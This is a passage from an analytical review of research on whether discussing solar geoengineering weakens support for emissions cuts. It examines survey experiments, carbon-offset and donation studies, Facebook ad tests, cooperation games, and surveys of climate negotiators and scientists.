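The text had clearer effects on what people believed. Those who read about SAI agreed more strongly, by 0.195 standard deviations, that without emissions cuts now the world would probably have to use "unproven technologies with harmful consequences". Their confidence that technology could solve global warming without significant emissions cuts fell by 0.144 standard deviations, a larger effect than the decarbonisation message had. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Worry about warming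 rose by only 0.036 standard deviations across everyone who had read about SAI (p = 0.066), although the group that read only about SAI was significantly more worried than the control group.

On this evidence, the clarion call effect is real but has little influence on policy support. After reading about SAI, people saw climate change as a harder problem and were less likely to think technology would remove the need for emissions cuts, but they supported almost exactly the same policies as before. The results also give one reason to tell people about both measures together. Confidence that emissions cuts would limit warming was 0.079 standard deviations higher among people who read both messages, and slightly lower among those who read only the SAI message.

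Antoan and colleagues concluded that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research, as long as the public hears realistic messages about what solar geoengineering can do. Olaf Corry, a critic of this kind of experiment, called the conclusion a "huge leap" because public opinion is only one influence on climate policy. The conclusion also depends heavily on the messages being realistic, and nobody can guarantee that a company selling the technology, or a politician who dislikes carbon taxes, will describe it in terms as neutral as those of a university survey. The project received $5,000 from Chicago's Climate Systems Engineering initiative, which has an interest in such research going ahead, though the data are public and anyone can check the analysis.

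### How far the results reach

By 2022 Irvine had counted 13 relevant studies. One found lower support for emissions policies, seven found no significant effect or no evidence of moral hazard, and five found that people became more willing to cut emissions. Three years later Raimi, who reviews many papers on the question for journals, described a similar pattern, with mostly null results and a few small effects in either direction. Her account is useful because journals sometimes reject papers that find no effect, and she sees papers before journals decide whether to publish them.

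Irvine concluded that researchers could now dismiss what he calls the strong form of the objection, that discussing solar geoengineering will lead to smaller emissions cuts. This goes further than his evidence, because most of the studies measured opinions and none measured emissions. A simple count of studies also gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one, and treats a failure to find an effect as proof that none exists.

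The experiments are also very short, and Cherry's participants finished the entire survey in under five minutes. In ordinary life, someone may hear arguments about solar geoengineering many times over several years, from people they trust or distrust, and may discuss it with friends. An actual programme would be further still from the experimental setting, because people would be judging its effects on their own weather. Antoan and colleagues accept that the public could react to an actual programme altogether differently.

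The samples were not representative, but random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair. About 32% of Antoan's participants were in their thirties, compared with 18% of Americans, and only 3% were over 70, compared with 15%. University graduates were also overrepresented, and 59% of Cherry's sample were women. These imbalances would make the average effect misleading only if the underrepresented groups respond differently. Antoan's data showed faint signs that older people and those without degrees became more supportive of emissions cuts after reading about SAI, so a more representative sample might have shown a slightly larger increase. Weighting the answers to match the population did not make the effect significant.

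The results may not hold outside rich countries. The experiments described here took place in Britain and the United States, and people elsewhere may have different views about the technology and the governments that would control it.

Participants in an online survey can also support a carbon tax without paying anything. Some researchers have therefore offered participants real choices, such as donations to climate charities in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's study. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, used a group game in which players decide how much to cooperate.

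### What people expect of others

Many people find the moral hazard argument persuasive, although experiments rarely detect the effect in their participants. In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, Corner and Pidgeon (2014) gave each member of a representative sample of the British public a short argument either that geoengineering poses a moral hazard or that it does not. Participants found the moral hazard argument more convincing overall.

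GENIE, a project funded by the European Union, later ran a much larger survey of 30,284 people in 30 countries, using nationally representative samples. Baum's *Global Surveys Challenge Assumptions on Public Opinion of SRM* reports how strongly respondents agreed that solar geoengineering would decrease the motivation to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, on a scale from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement). The average was +0.40 in the Global South and +0.22 in the Global North. Both averages are much closer to neutral than to agreement, and since 75–80% of respondents typically said they knew little or nothing about the subject, many were probably forming a view as they answered.

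People in the Global South were more worried about this effect and more favourable to the technology. In middle-income countries, 62% of respondents at least somewhat supported deploying SAI, compared with 40% in high-income countries. Focus groups in 22 countries suggest why the two attitudes go together. Participants in the Global South expressed both more hope and deeper concern, and their complaints included that rich countries had failed to cut their emissions enough. Only about a third of survey respondents in both the Global South and the Global North wanted an international ban.

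Respondents may overestimate how easily other people are swayed, so their expectation that motivation will fall is not evidence that it does. But the statement in the GENIE surveys did not specify whose motivation would fall, and respondents who agreed with it may have been thinking of oil companies or foreign governments rather than ordinary citizens.

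## Experiments with money, clicks and group games

To get closer to real decisions than a survey can, some researchers have told people about solar geoengineering, given them money, and recorded whether they spent it on the climate. Others have counted clicks on petitions and advertisements. Economists have also built games in which small groups must pay to prevent a simulated disaster, and have offered some groups a cheap technology as a fallback. The sums are small, but participants give up the money they spend, and the games show how people behave when their losses depend partly on what others do.

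### Carbon offsets in Germany

In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2015), Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz gave €10 each to 658 members of a German online panel. Participants could spend any whole number of euros on carbon offsets and keep the rest. The offsets paid for emissions cuts elsewhere, for example by helping to build renewable energy systems. Each offset cost €1 and saved 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about as much as a car emits between Hamburg and Berlin.

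Everyone first read about climate change, emissions cuts and adaptation. One randomly chosen group also read that stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) could slow warming much faster than emissions cuts, but that it might harm ecosystems, the ozone layer and human health, and might cause political conflict. Another group read an equally long text about the future climate, so that Merk and her colleagues could separate the effect of learning about SAI from the effect of reading more.

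People who read only the basic text bought 4.00 offsets on average, those who read more about the climate bought 4.22, and those who read about SAI bought 4.59. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The published margins of error imply that the effect of reading about SAI, compared with the basic text, was between a fall of about 0.1 offsets and a rise of about 1.3, so a large fall is unlikely.

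Merk and colleagues nonetheless reported a rise, which became significant when they adjusted for other differences between participants (0.77 extra offsets, p = 0.011). This adjustment has the same weakness as the one in the American carbon tax referendum, because it relied on answers that participants gave after reading the texts. Participants apparently decided how many offsets to buy before they were asked whether they felt morally obliged to help and whether they thought offsets were effective, so they may have brought their answers into line with that decision.

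They also left out 604 of the 1,262 people who completed the experiment, mostly for finishing in under 12 minutes or answering "don't know" to an important question. Either could depend on which text a person had read, so the remaining groups may not have been fully alike. The evidence that knowledge of SAI does not reduce people's efforts, as the title claims, is stronger than the evidence that it increases them.

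The experiment also tests the "clarion call" explanation. Of those who read about SAI, 42% said that it made climate change seem more threatening, and 3% said less threatening. But people whose alarm had not changed bought about as many extra offsets as people who had become more alarmed. Merk and her colleagues therefore preferred another explanation, that people bought offsets to make the use of SAI less likely. They noted that purchases rose among people who doubted that SAI would work well or could not judge whether it would. But purchases also rose among people who approved of laboratory research on SAI, which fits this explanation less well.

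Participants who thought SAI would be effective had the best reason to buy fewer offsets. Merk and her colleagues found no significant drop in this group's purchases, but the group was small, and the results don't rule out a drop of more than one offset.

### Donations, petitions and equivalence testing

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo designed their experiment to hide its subject from participants, since people who realise that a study is about the climate may give the answers they think the experimenter wants. In March 2022 they recruited Americans for a study of current topics, and 2,284 passed the checks on attention and understanding. Everyone read three short texts, including one about abortion and one about CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. The other was about solar geoengineering for some participants, ordinary ways of cutting emissions for others, and racism for the rest.

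Participants could earn up to 30 pence in a quiz on the texts and either keep the money or donate it to one of three charities, including one that works on climate change. They also saw links to three real petitions, one of them about the climate, and Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo recorded who clicked. Either before or after the donations and petitions, at random, participants rated a carbon tax and other policies and said how likely they were to reduce their own emissions in the next twelve months. To encourage honest ratings, the experimenters paid a small bonus for answers that proved more common than participants had predicted, a scheme in which honesty is the best strategy as long as everyone else is honest.

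| Outcome | Text on racism | Text on emissions cuts | Text on solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

The main analysis compared people who had read about solar geoengineering with people who had read about racism. The two groups did not differ significantly in any of these four outcomes or in the size of their donations.

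Such a result is ambiguous, because an experiment can miss an effect that exists. An equivalence test instead assumes that there is a meaningful effect unless the data rule it out. Researchers choose a range of effects, from −d to +d, that they consider negligible, then test separately whether the data rule out an effect below −d and an effect above +d. If b is the estimated effect and s is its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, then both (b + d)/s and (d − b)/s must exceed a critical value, about 2.33 for a test at the 1% level.

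Information about solar geoengineering had an estimated effect of −0.030 standardised units on support for the carbon tax, with a standard error of about 0.018. With equivalence bounds of ±0.075, the two test statistics are 2.50 and 5.83, so the test rejects effects of 0.075 or more in either direction. The other outcomes also passed the test, and Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo concluded that the information has no effect, or a negligible one, on support for emissions cuts.

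How reassuring this is depends on whether 0.075 is negligible. These units also rescale the variable that records who read which text, so a coefficient of 0.075 corresponds to a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations between the two groups. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo translate it as about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, or 5 percentage points in the share of people who donate. Only about 15% donated, so a loss of nearly a third of the donors would still have counted as negligible.

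The estimates are tighter than the bound, and make a fall in donations of more than about 3 percentage points unlikely. The results are least reassuring for the carbon tax, the outcome closest to public policy. Support for it was 0.08 points lower among people who had read about solar geoengineering, with a likely range from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.01. When Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo narrowed the negligible range to 0.05, the carbon tax result failed the test, so the experiment does not rule out a small fall in support for the tax.

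The table also shows a larger gap, between the intentions of people who read about solar geoengineering (3.25) and those of people who read about emissions cuts (3.45). Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo test this gap in an appendix, though they had not planned the comparison in advance. It is significant at their strict 1% threshold (standardised effect −0.063, standard error 0.022). They deny that it is evidence of moral hazard, because people who read about solar geoengineering did not have significantly lower intentions than people who read about racism. In their view, the gap arose because the text on emissions cuts raised people's intentions and the text on solar geoengineering did not.

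This result addresses the worry that knowing about solar geoengineering lowers motivation below its usual level, but not the worry that the subject competes with emissions cuts for attention. If a newspaper runs its only climate story on solar geoengineering, readers miss a story about emissions cuts that might have encouraged them to act. The difference between people who read about solar geoengineering and people who read about emissions cuts is only weak evidence that this matters, because it was significant for just one of the five outcomes. Slightly more people donated to the climate charity after reading about solar geoengineering than after reading about emissions cuts.

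The stakes were also tiny. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite research in which stake size made little difference to donations unless the stakes were extremely high, but a person's willingness to give away 30 pence is still a poor predictor of whether they would accept a higher energy bill. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also acknowledge that hiding the important text among two others may have made its message too weak to change anyone's behaviour.

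### Advertisements on Facebook

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner chose a large sample over depth. They showed advertisements for a large American environmental organisation to about 340,000 Facebook users in 2018 and 2019, and counted how many "liked" the organisation's page or signed up for its newsletter. Liking the page takes one click but is public, whereas signing up takes more effort and is private.

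In the first experiment, 1.88% of 171,607 users liked the page. Some advertisements presented solar geoengineering as a possible part of "rational" or "sensible" climate policy, and others used the same wording about clean technology. Neither wording produced a significant difference in likes. A hostile advertisement called solar geoengineering the oil industry's latest excuse, and a comparison advertisement attacked the industry without mentioning the technology. Among users interested in the environment, mentioning solar geoengineering in the attack raised the share of conservatives who liked the page by 0.61 percentage points and lowered the share of liberals who did by 0.74 points. Merk and Wagner attribute this to the comparison advertisement, which liberals liked and conservatives did not.

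In their abstract, Merk and Wagner report little or no support for either moral hazard or its reverse, except with extreme messengers and framings, but the newsletter experiment does not fit this summary. When an advertisement asked for help with reducing emissions without mentioning any other technology, 2.06% of liberals signed up. When another version described solar geoengineering, told readers not to be distracted by it, and asked for the same help, 0.89% of liberals signed up. The share of moderates fell from 1.34% to 0.86%, and conservatives showed no significant change. In the body of the article, Merk and Wagner describe these declines as crowding out.

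The fall in sign-ups among liberals and moderates may be due to the advertisement's length or unfamiliar subject rather than the prospect of cheap cooling. The advertisement that mentioned solar geoengineering was about 50% longer, and a longer text may lose readers who are scrolling through a feed. Sign-ups in both groups also fell when the advertisement discussed carbon removal. A real loss of commitment should also have appeared when Merk and Wagner used the same material to ask for likes, but the version that warned against being distracted by solar geoengineering attracted more moderates than the standard one (3.56% against 2.55%) and made no significant difference among liberals.

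Facebook's software also helped decide who saw each advertisement, favouring people who were likely to respond. Merk and Wagner limited its influence by targeting liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, but could not guarantee that the people who saw different versions were alike. Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, which Wagner had co-directed, helped fund the work.

### A group game with a second chance

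Someone who buys an offset or clicks on a petition does not have to consider what other people will do with solar geoengineering. A government does, because another country's programme would change its climate too. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, built this into a game for 120 students at an American university. The students played online in groups of three, and each round went as follows:

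1. Each player received 100 units of play money, which counted towards a real payment.
2. Players decided separately how much to invest in protecting the group from a coming loss. This stood for emissions cuts, because each unit cost one player but reduced the losses of all three.
3. In groups with the solar geoengineering option, players saw the result and then each chose a level of cooling, free of charge.
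4. The highest level that anyone chose applied to the whole group. Players had different ideal levels, and either too much or too little cooling cost them money. No level could prevent all of the loss.

Without the option, the group would do best if everyone invested everything, but standard theory predicts that selfish players will invest nothing. Real players usually start somewhere in between and invest less as the rounds go on.

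In the first five rounds, when nobody had the option, average investment was almost the same among the students who would later receive it (48.1 units) and those who would not (47.7). Over the next ten rounds, investment averaged 32.6 units without the option and 40.99 with it (p = 0.029). Investment fell in both groups, but the option slowed the decline.

The likely reason is that players feared each other's choices. Groups ended up with about 25% more cooling than was best for them as a whole, and in about 80% of cases the player who wanted the most cooling, whom economists call the free driver, was responsible. A player who disliked heavy cooling could reduce the need for it by investing more in protection beforehand.

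Cherry and colleagues made the effects of the technology certain to concentrate on how players respond to each other. Certainty also made the technology more attractive, which should have encouraged players to rely on it and invest less. But the experimenters introduced a new rule after the fifth round for only some of the students, and any change may have revived those students' interest in cooperating. A comparison group given an unrelated new rule would have helped to show whether it did.

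### When the technology can fail

In the game just described, the option was a nuisance to some players but never a disaster. *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) tested an option that could be disastrous. Its 104 participants played in groups of four with 200 tokens between them. Each token contributed protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so 100 tokens gave full protection. If a group contributed less than that, any single player could deploy the technology for the whole group for free. Everyone kept all their remaining tokens if it worked and lost them all if it failed. Players knew the odds before they decided how much to contribute.

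| Chance that the technology works | Average group contribution, in tokens | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Players who chose to deploy when their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 77.9 | 7.7% | – |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% | 6.8% |

Contributions were significantly higher than without the technology at odds of 50%, 30% and 10%. A model of players who care only about their own average winnings instead predicted that contributions would fall at 90% and generally at 50%, and stay the same at 30% and 10%. When players started with unequal sums, the increase came mainly from the richer ones.

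Fear of a reckless partner would explain the result, since a group could ensure that nobody had the opportunity to deploy by reaching 100 tokens. The players had some reason for this fear. If each of four players has a 15.3% chance of deploying and they decide independently, the chance that at least one deploys is about 49%. The same calculation gives about 25% even when the technology had only a 10% chance of working.

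When the technology had a 90% chance of working, contributions were lower than without it, though not significantly. When players start with 50 tokens each, full protection costs each of them 25, leaving 25. If nobody contributes and someone deploys the technology, each player can expect 45 on average. Players who cared only about their average winnings would therefore have contributed less.

This game is good evidence that people will pay to avoid a dangerous gamble that someone else could take on their behalf. It is weaker evidence about solar geoengineering, because Cherry and colleagues chose how dangerous the gamble was. SAI might alter rainfall or damage the ozone layer, but few people expect its failure to leave everyone with nothing. Players might have contributed less if the side effect had been milder.

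A 2026 game experiment by Cherry and colleagues supports this suspicion. They varied both how well the technology reduced climate damage and how certain its effects were. Having the technology available again generally raised contributions, but contributions fell significantly as it became more effective and less uncertain. Players who stood to gain most from it tended to contribute less, and those it could harm contributed more.

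This matters for the dispute over research because one purpose of research is to reduce uncertainty about the technology. If scientists found that it worked well, they might remove some of the fear that made players contribute. If they found serious side effects, the games suggest that people would have more reason to cut emissions. Blackstock and colleagues made a similar argument in 2009.

### Citizens and policymakers

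In *Climate Games* (2024), Andrews, Delton and Kline describe a game in which one person controls geoengineering and others pay for emissions cuts. They first reported it in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). Players recruited online formed groups of five. Four were "citizens", who each had 100 tokens worth a cent apiece. A disaster would wipe out all their tokens unless they contributed a total of 160, an average of 40 each. The fifth player, a "policymaker", had 60 tokens and would also lose them in the disaster, but could not contribute.

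The policymaker decided whether to use geoengineering, which cost nothing, could not do harm, and would prevent the disaster completely if it worked. The computer set the chance of success at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% and showed it only to the policymaker. The citizens learned whether the policymaker had used geoengineering and then decided how much to contribute.

Andrews and colleagues deliberately made it easy for citizens to slacken, since this technology could solve the whole problem without side effects. Citizens still had a reason to contribute, because each kept 60 tokens for certain if everyone gave 40. If nobody contributed, each could expect 50 at even odds, the average of the five possibilities. In practice the gap was smaller, because policymakers used the technology more often when the odds were good. Even so, citizens contributed about the same amount whether or not the policymaker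 had used it.

Knowing the five possible odds may have kept the citizens realistic, so in a second experiment Andrews and colleagues hid the odds from half of them and added groups that heard nothing about geoengineering. Citizens contributed about 50 tokens in every version, and only very slightly less in those that mentioned geoengineering. People who knew almost nothing about how well the technology worked did not become noticeably complacent.

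The policymakers in the first experiment were more cautious than they needed to be. Almost all of them (99%) used the technology when its chance of success was 90%, but only 39% did when the chance was 10%, although using it was free and could only help. Andrews and colleagues conclude that policymakers expected citizens to contribute less if the technology was used. That fear would lead them to refuse it at low odds, when the group still depended on citizens' contributions, and accept it at high odds, when those contributions hardly mattered.

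The pattern fits this explanation, but a policymaker might also have refused because a one-in-ten chance seemed pointless or because geoengineering sounded sinister. Refusing did little damage, since a group that raised 160 tokens lost nothing and a group that failed lost only a 10% chance of rescue. The players were also ordinary online workers, and real officials may judge the public differently. Still, the game shows how a mistaken fear of moral hazard could itself do harm, by leading someone to withhold a safe technology from people who would have kept contributing. This lesson is harder to apply to SAI, whose risks would justify caution even if people cut emissions just as much.

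### What the rules leave out

In all of these games, players who contribute too little risk losing their own money within the hour. The games therefore test risk compensation rather than moral hazard in the strict sense, where someone else bears the risk. Much of the danger from slower emissions cuts would fall on later generations, so the results provide little evidence of how far people would protect their descendants. Andrews and colleagues describe other disaster games in which players can pay only to protect a different group, and experimenters could add that feature to a game about solar geoengineering.

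The players also learned about the technology from an experimenter who had no reason to mislead them. They knew what it could do, or at least knew that they did not know the odds. Nobody exaggerated its safety or argued that cutting emissions was a waste of money, and the players did not belong to parties that had already taken sides. Even the policymaker in Andrews and colleagues' game had nothing to gain if the citizens contributed less. A climate law, by contrast, has to survive elections and lobbying by companies that would profit from its defeat.

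## From public opinion to policy: politicians, negotiators and experts

The surveys and games mostly tested ordinary voters, students and online workers, few of whom will set an emissions target. Andrews and colleagues recruited even the "policymakers" in their game online. Corry (2025), writing on a geoengineering mailing list, argued that experiments on the public cannot settle whether research is safe for climate policy, because opinion and policy are only loosely connected in most countries. He expects the connection to be looser still for solar geoengineering, because elites would probably have more say over it than over emissions cuts or adaptation. Research could also be used to justify weaker cuts through party politics, ideology or markets, even if voters' views never changed. He accepted that the experiments might mean more in a highly participatory democracy, perhaps Switzerland.

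His main example was the United States, where polls consistently find majorities in favor of cutting emissions faster and joining international climate treaties, but the government has done neither. A few weeks before he wrote, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had announced that his department would return to the treasury billions of dollars set aside for green projects, and argued that climate action had made energy more expensive (Noor, 2025).

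The example shows that majority support is not enough to secure a policy, but support may still make a difference, since American policy might be even weaker without it. Corry's claim that elites would decide is also a judgement, for which he gave no data. But politicians are also worth studying because voters may come to follow them on this subject, as Raimi expects. According to Policy & Politics, political leaders are currently giving voters few cues. If leaders do take sides, their decisions could cause changes in public support rather than result from them.

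Politicians may also have more to gain from delay. In one of two letters published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2021 under the title *Solar Climate Intervention*, a research fellow at Lancaster University argued that politicians and businesses have stronger incentives than individuals to seize on excuses. In the other, a Harvard professor of public policy questioned whether governments would respond as the theory predicts. The usual reasoning is that solar geoengineering makes each further emissions cut less valuable, so a government will make fewer cuts. This assumes that the government was already making the right amount, and the professor pointed out that governments have fallen far short of that. This weakens the prediction but does not reverse it, because a government that does not weigh costs and benefits carefully might also reduce its emissions cuts by more than the technology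 justified.

### MacCracken's reply

MacCracken, who has worked on climate change for 50 years, answered Corry on the same list. He argued that the moral hazard objection itself needs rethinking, because wind and solar are now the cheapest sources of electricity and he could not see countries returning to coal or oil. He did not defend the opinion experiments. He said that American efforts to revive coal were costing consumers billions, and he doubted that they could last. He also warned that emissions were still rising and that people would die from heat and storms while experts debated. He compared the debate to arguing over whether a tourniquet has full approval while an accident victim bleeds.

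Cheap clean power weakens one step in the objection, from weaker climate policy to higher emissions, but the objection does not require a return to coal. A government can also do harm by letting existing power plants run for longer, or by neglecting sectors where clean technology still costs more. Emissions are rising, as MacCracken himself observes, so low prices have not yet been enough to cut them. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* puts the growth in global carbon dioxide emissions at 3% over the nine years after the Paris Agreement, compared with 14% over the nine years before. The tourniquet comparison holds only if the patient still reaches a hospital, which critics of the research doubt.

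### What climate negotiators think

Negotiators are closer to policy than the public is, and two surveys have asked them about solar geoengineering. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019), in *Climate experts’ views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change*, surveyed 723 people around 2015. About 70% were national delegates to the UN climate talks, and the rest were scientists who had worked for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Cherry et al. (2024), in *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification*, repeated some of the questions with people who had registered for the 2021 and 2022 talks. They separated national delegates from observers, who represent campaign groups and international organisations.

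| Group | Include it in the climate talks | More research | Use it in a climate emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| National delegates, around 2015 | 50% | 64% | 68% |
| IPCC scientists, around 2015 | 31% | 31% | 52% |
| National delegates, later survey | 49.7% | 54.1% | 44.6% |
| Observers, later survey | 31.3% | 35.6% | 28.0% |

The apparent fall in delegates' support for emergency use is partly due to how the two teams counted responses. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger excluded people who had no opinion, and counting them as unsupportive would lower the 68% to about 54%. Both surveys found delegates more favourable than scientists or observers. This does not in itself indicate moral hazard, since a delegate can support research and also want emissions cut as fast as possible.

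In *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg reports that respondents with more confidence in countries' emissions pledges were more likely to want more research, while those who expected severe damage worldwide were 18 percentage points less likely to want it, other things being equal. She had expected people who had lost faith in emissions cuts to be more open to the technology. Her prediction held only for people who feared for their own country. Respondents who expected severe damage at home were 24 points more likely to want research, or 18 points once the analysis allowed for national income.

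Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger also found that delegates and scientists who rated emissions targets, adaptation and other standard topics as highly important were more likely to want geoengineering on the agenda. This suggests that respondents saw the measures as complements, though some may simply rate every topic as important. The result about confidence in pledges is also inconclusive. People who think current pledges are adequate may feel the least urgency about further cuts, so a critic could reasonably worry if they also favour solar geoengineering. The survey measured beliefs and preferences at one moment, so it cannot show whether learning about the technology changed anyone's view of emissions cuts.

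Cherry et al. addressed the objection more directly by asking what would happen if the UN talks formally included SAI. The most common answer, from 46.2%, was that countries would become less likely to meet the Paris emissions targets. Almost as many (44.7%) thought innovative ways of cutting emissions would become less likely. Among respondents who opposed using SAI even in an emergency, 68% gave the crowding out of emissions cuts as a reason. The only more common reason was that SAI is too risky (81%).

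Delegates know the talks firsthand, so their forecast deserves more weight than the public's guesses about how other people will react. But they may have been thinking of conflict between countries, which almost two-thirds (65.8%) also expected to increase in the talks. A dispute over who controls the temperature could use up time and goodwill without making anyone less willing to cut emissions. Delegates from the Global South, who would gain most if the technology reduced climate damage, were more optimistic than those from the Global North about its effect on the Paris targets.

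The sample is also a weakness. Cherry et al. sent 22,760 invitations, and 871 people took part, or 4.4% of those whose addresses worked. People with strong views on the technology may have been more likely to answer. The results broadly match those of earlier surveys, which is somewhat reassuring, but those surveys also relied on volunteers.

### Scientists and specialists

Governments get most of their information about solar geoengineering from researchers, although researchers do not set targets either. Earlier interview studies found that experts regard SAI as especially risky and put emissions cuts first. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?*, tested whether specialists in the technology were an exception. In April 2015 they asked climate researchers to imagine designing a global climate strategy up to 2030 and divide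 its budget among four measures. On average, the 253 experts in the final sample gave 54% to emissions cuts, 28% to adaptation, 12% to carbon removal and 5% to radiation management, which is mainly solar geoengineering.

Specialists in radiation management gave their own field about 1.3 percentage points more than other experts did. They also gave emissions cuts 3.2 points more, with a likely range from 2 points less to 8.5 points more. Specialists in adaptation, who study subjects such as sea walls and drought, gave emissions cuts 11 points less. If working on an alternative weakens researchers' commitment to emissions cuts, these figures show signs of it only among adaptation specialists, whose research few critics want to restrict.

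The exercise was flawed, as Merk and colleagues point out, because experts divided a budget of unspecified size. An expert who wanted to spend less on climate policy overall could still give emissions cuts a large share. Just over half of the sample worked in Germany, where the debate is unusually critical of the technology. Scientists also choose their field, so those who studied solar geoengineering in 2015 may have started out more worried about the climate than their colleagues, which could hide a later loss of commitment.

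Many scientists expect the effect in other people. Dinneen and Cuff (2025), in *Climate scientists expect attempts to dim the sun by 2100*, report on a New Scientist survey of nearly 800 researchers who contributed to the latest IPCC assessment, of whom 120 replied. According to SRM360's *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century*, 68% of respondents named reduced support for emissions cuts as a serious risk. Climate scientists have no special knowledge of how a finance ministry would react to the technology, though they are well placed to judge its effects on rainfall.

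SRM360's *Emissions survey* asked respondents to estimate, as a percentage, how much later or sooner the world would reach emissions milestones because of solar geoengineering. In November 2025, SRM360 staff invited people in the organisation's database of researchers, and others in the solar geoengineering community, to take part. A 10% delay to a milestone 30 years away would presumably mean three years. SRM360 plotted each answer on a scale that ran to 30% in one direction and 40% in the other, and it describes expert views as ranging from slower to faster decarbonisation.

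Only 29 people answered, so even with a random sample of all experts, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The respondents chose to take part, and most presumably belonged to a field that few people would enter if they thought it would seriously harm emissions cuts. A larger sample of the same community would reduce the margin of error but not this bias. The respondents were also forecasting how governments would react to a technology that no government has used, so they had no past cases to draw on.

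### Has any government changed its target?

There seems to be no documented case of a government weakening an emissions target and giving solar geoengineering as its reason, or of one strengthening a target to avoid needing the technology. Such a case would be the most direct evidence of an effect on policy.

Mail & Guardian's *US answer to global warming* (2007) described the Bush administration's comments on a draft IPCC report. The administration asked the panel to tell policymakers that "modifying solar radiance" might be an important strategy if emissions cuts failed, and it called research on the subject "important insurance". In the same comments, it tried to steer the report away from supporting a new treaty with binding targets and asked for more emphasis on the benefits of voluntary agreements. A columnist in Outlook India's *Smoke and Mirrors* suggested that the real aim was insurance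 "against the need to cut emissions".

He may have been right about the motive, but it is hard to blame the technology for the policy. The United States pulled out of the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set binding limits for industrialised countries, in 2001, five years before Crutzen's essay reopened debate on solar geoengineering. Physics Today's *Russia to Ratify Climate Protocol* (2004) gives the stated reasons for the withdrawal as the cost and the lenient treatment of developing countries. The administration already opposed binding cuts before it found this further argument for its position.

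Russia had a similar case in Yuri Izrael, an influential scientist who had run the Soviet weather service and chaired an IPCC working group. *Soviet and Russian perspectives on geoengineering and climate management* (Oldfield and Poberezhskaya, 2023) describes how he opposed the Kyoto Protocol from at least 2002 and later promoted stratospheric aerosols as a far cheaper way to deal with warming. His team sprayed aerosols from a helicopter and from vehicles to test how much sunlight they blocked. In 2011 he and a colleague suggested that, if the warming were offset, extra carbon dioxide might benefit farming. Critics of the research fear this reasoning because it treats carbon dioxide as useful rather than dangerous.

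President Putin's cabinet recommended ratifying the Kyoto Protocol in 2004, despite Izrael's opposition. Senior scientists at the Main Geophysical Observatory in St Petersburg attacked his later proposals in print and called for a shift away from fossil fuels. After Izrael died in 2014, the director of his former institute described aerosols as a way to "buy time" for the move to a low-carbon economy. Izrael had objected to Kyoto before he began campaigning for aerosols. His case, like the American one, therefore looks more like an opponent of the treaty adopting a new argument than a supporter of emissions cuts losing interest.

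The lack of a clear case counts against a strong version of the objection. If talk of solar geoengineering were enough to make governments openly abandon their targets, one of them would probably have done so in the twenty years since Crutzen wrote. But the lack of a case is little evidence against weaker versions. No minister can yet promise voters a working technology, and one who wants lower targets can give more familiar reasons, such as the energy prices that Wright cited. The prospect of solar geoengineering might also keep a government from proposing a stronger target, and there would then be no announcement to find.

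Officials may be discussing solar geoengineering privately. In *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, Hiar (2026) reports that, according to two former government insiders, policymakers in the United States and the European Union were considering the technology but would not yet admit this in public. One of the insiders, Cynthia Scharf, had led climate communications for the UN secretary-general. Neither account shows that anyone has linked the technology to weaker targets, but both indicate that officials' public silence is a poor measure of their private thinking.

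### How to test the effect on policy

The effect on governments is hard to measure because failing climate policy itself encourages interest in solar geoengineering. In Canada, for example, emissions by September 2026 were only 10.3% below their 2005 level, and the prime minister had acknowledged that the 2030 target was out of reach. The Pembina Institute's *Canada is missing its climate targets* (2026) responded by asking whether it was time to talk about solar geoengineering. Someone who later compared countries would see both weak emissions cuts and a debate about the technology in Canada, and might wrongly conclude that the debate had weakened the cuts.

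Comparing a country's climate policy before and after it funds research cannot show whether the research caused any change, but adding a similar country without a research programme helps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government tightens its legal limit on emissions by 2% a year before it funds research and by 1% a year afterwards, while a neighbour with no programme slows from 2% to 1.2% over the same period. Most of the slowdown then had some other cause, such as a recession or an energy crisis, and the research could explain only 0.2 percentage points of it. This calculation works only if the two countries' limits would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which the researcher should check over several earlier years. The estimate is also unreliable while so few governments fund research on any scale, because a single election in one of them could produce the whole difference.

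The choice of measure also matters. Annual emissions vary with the weather and the economy, and a government can announce a distant target without changing its policies. Carbon prices, legal limits and spending on clean energy are closer to what ministers decide. The researcher should also name the measure in advance.

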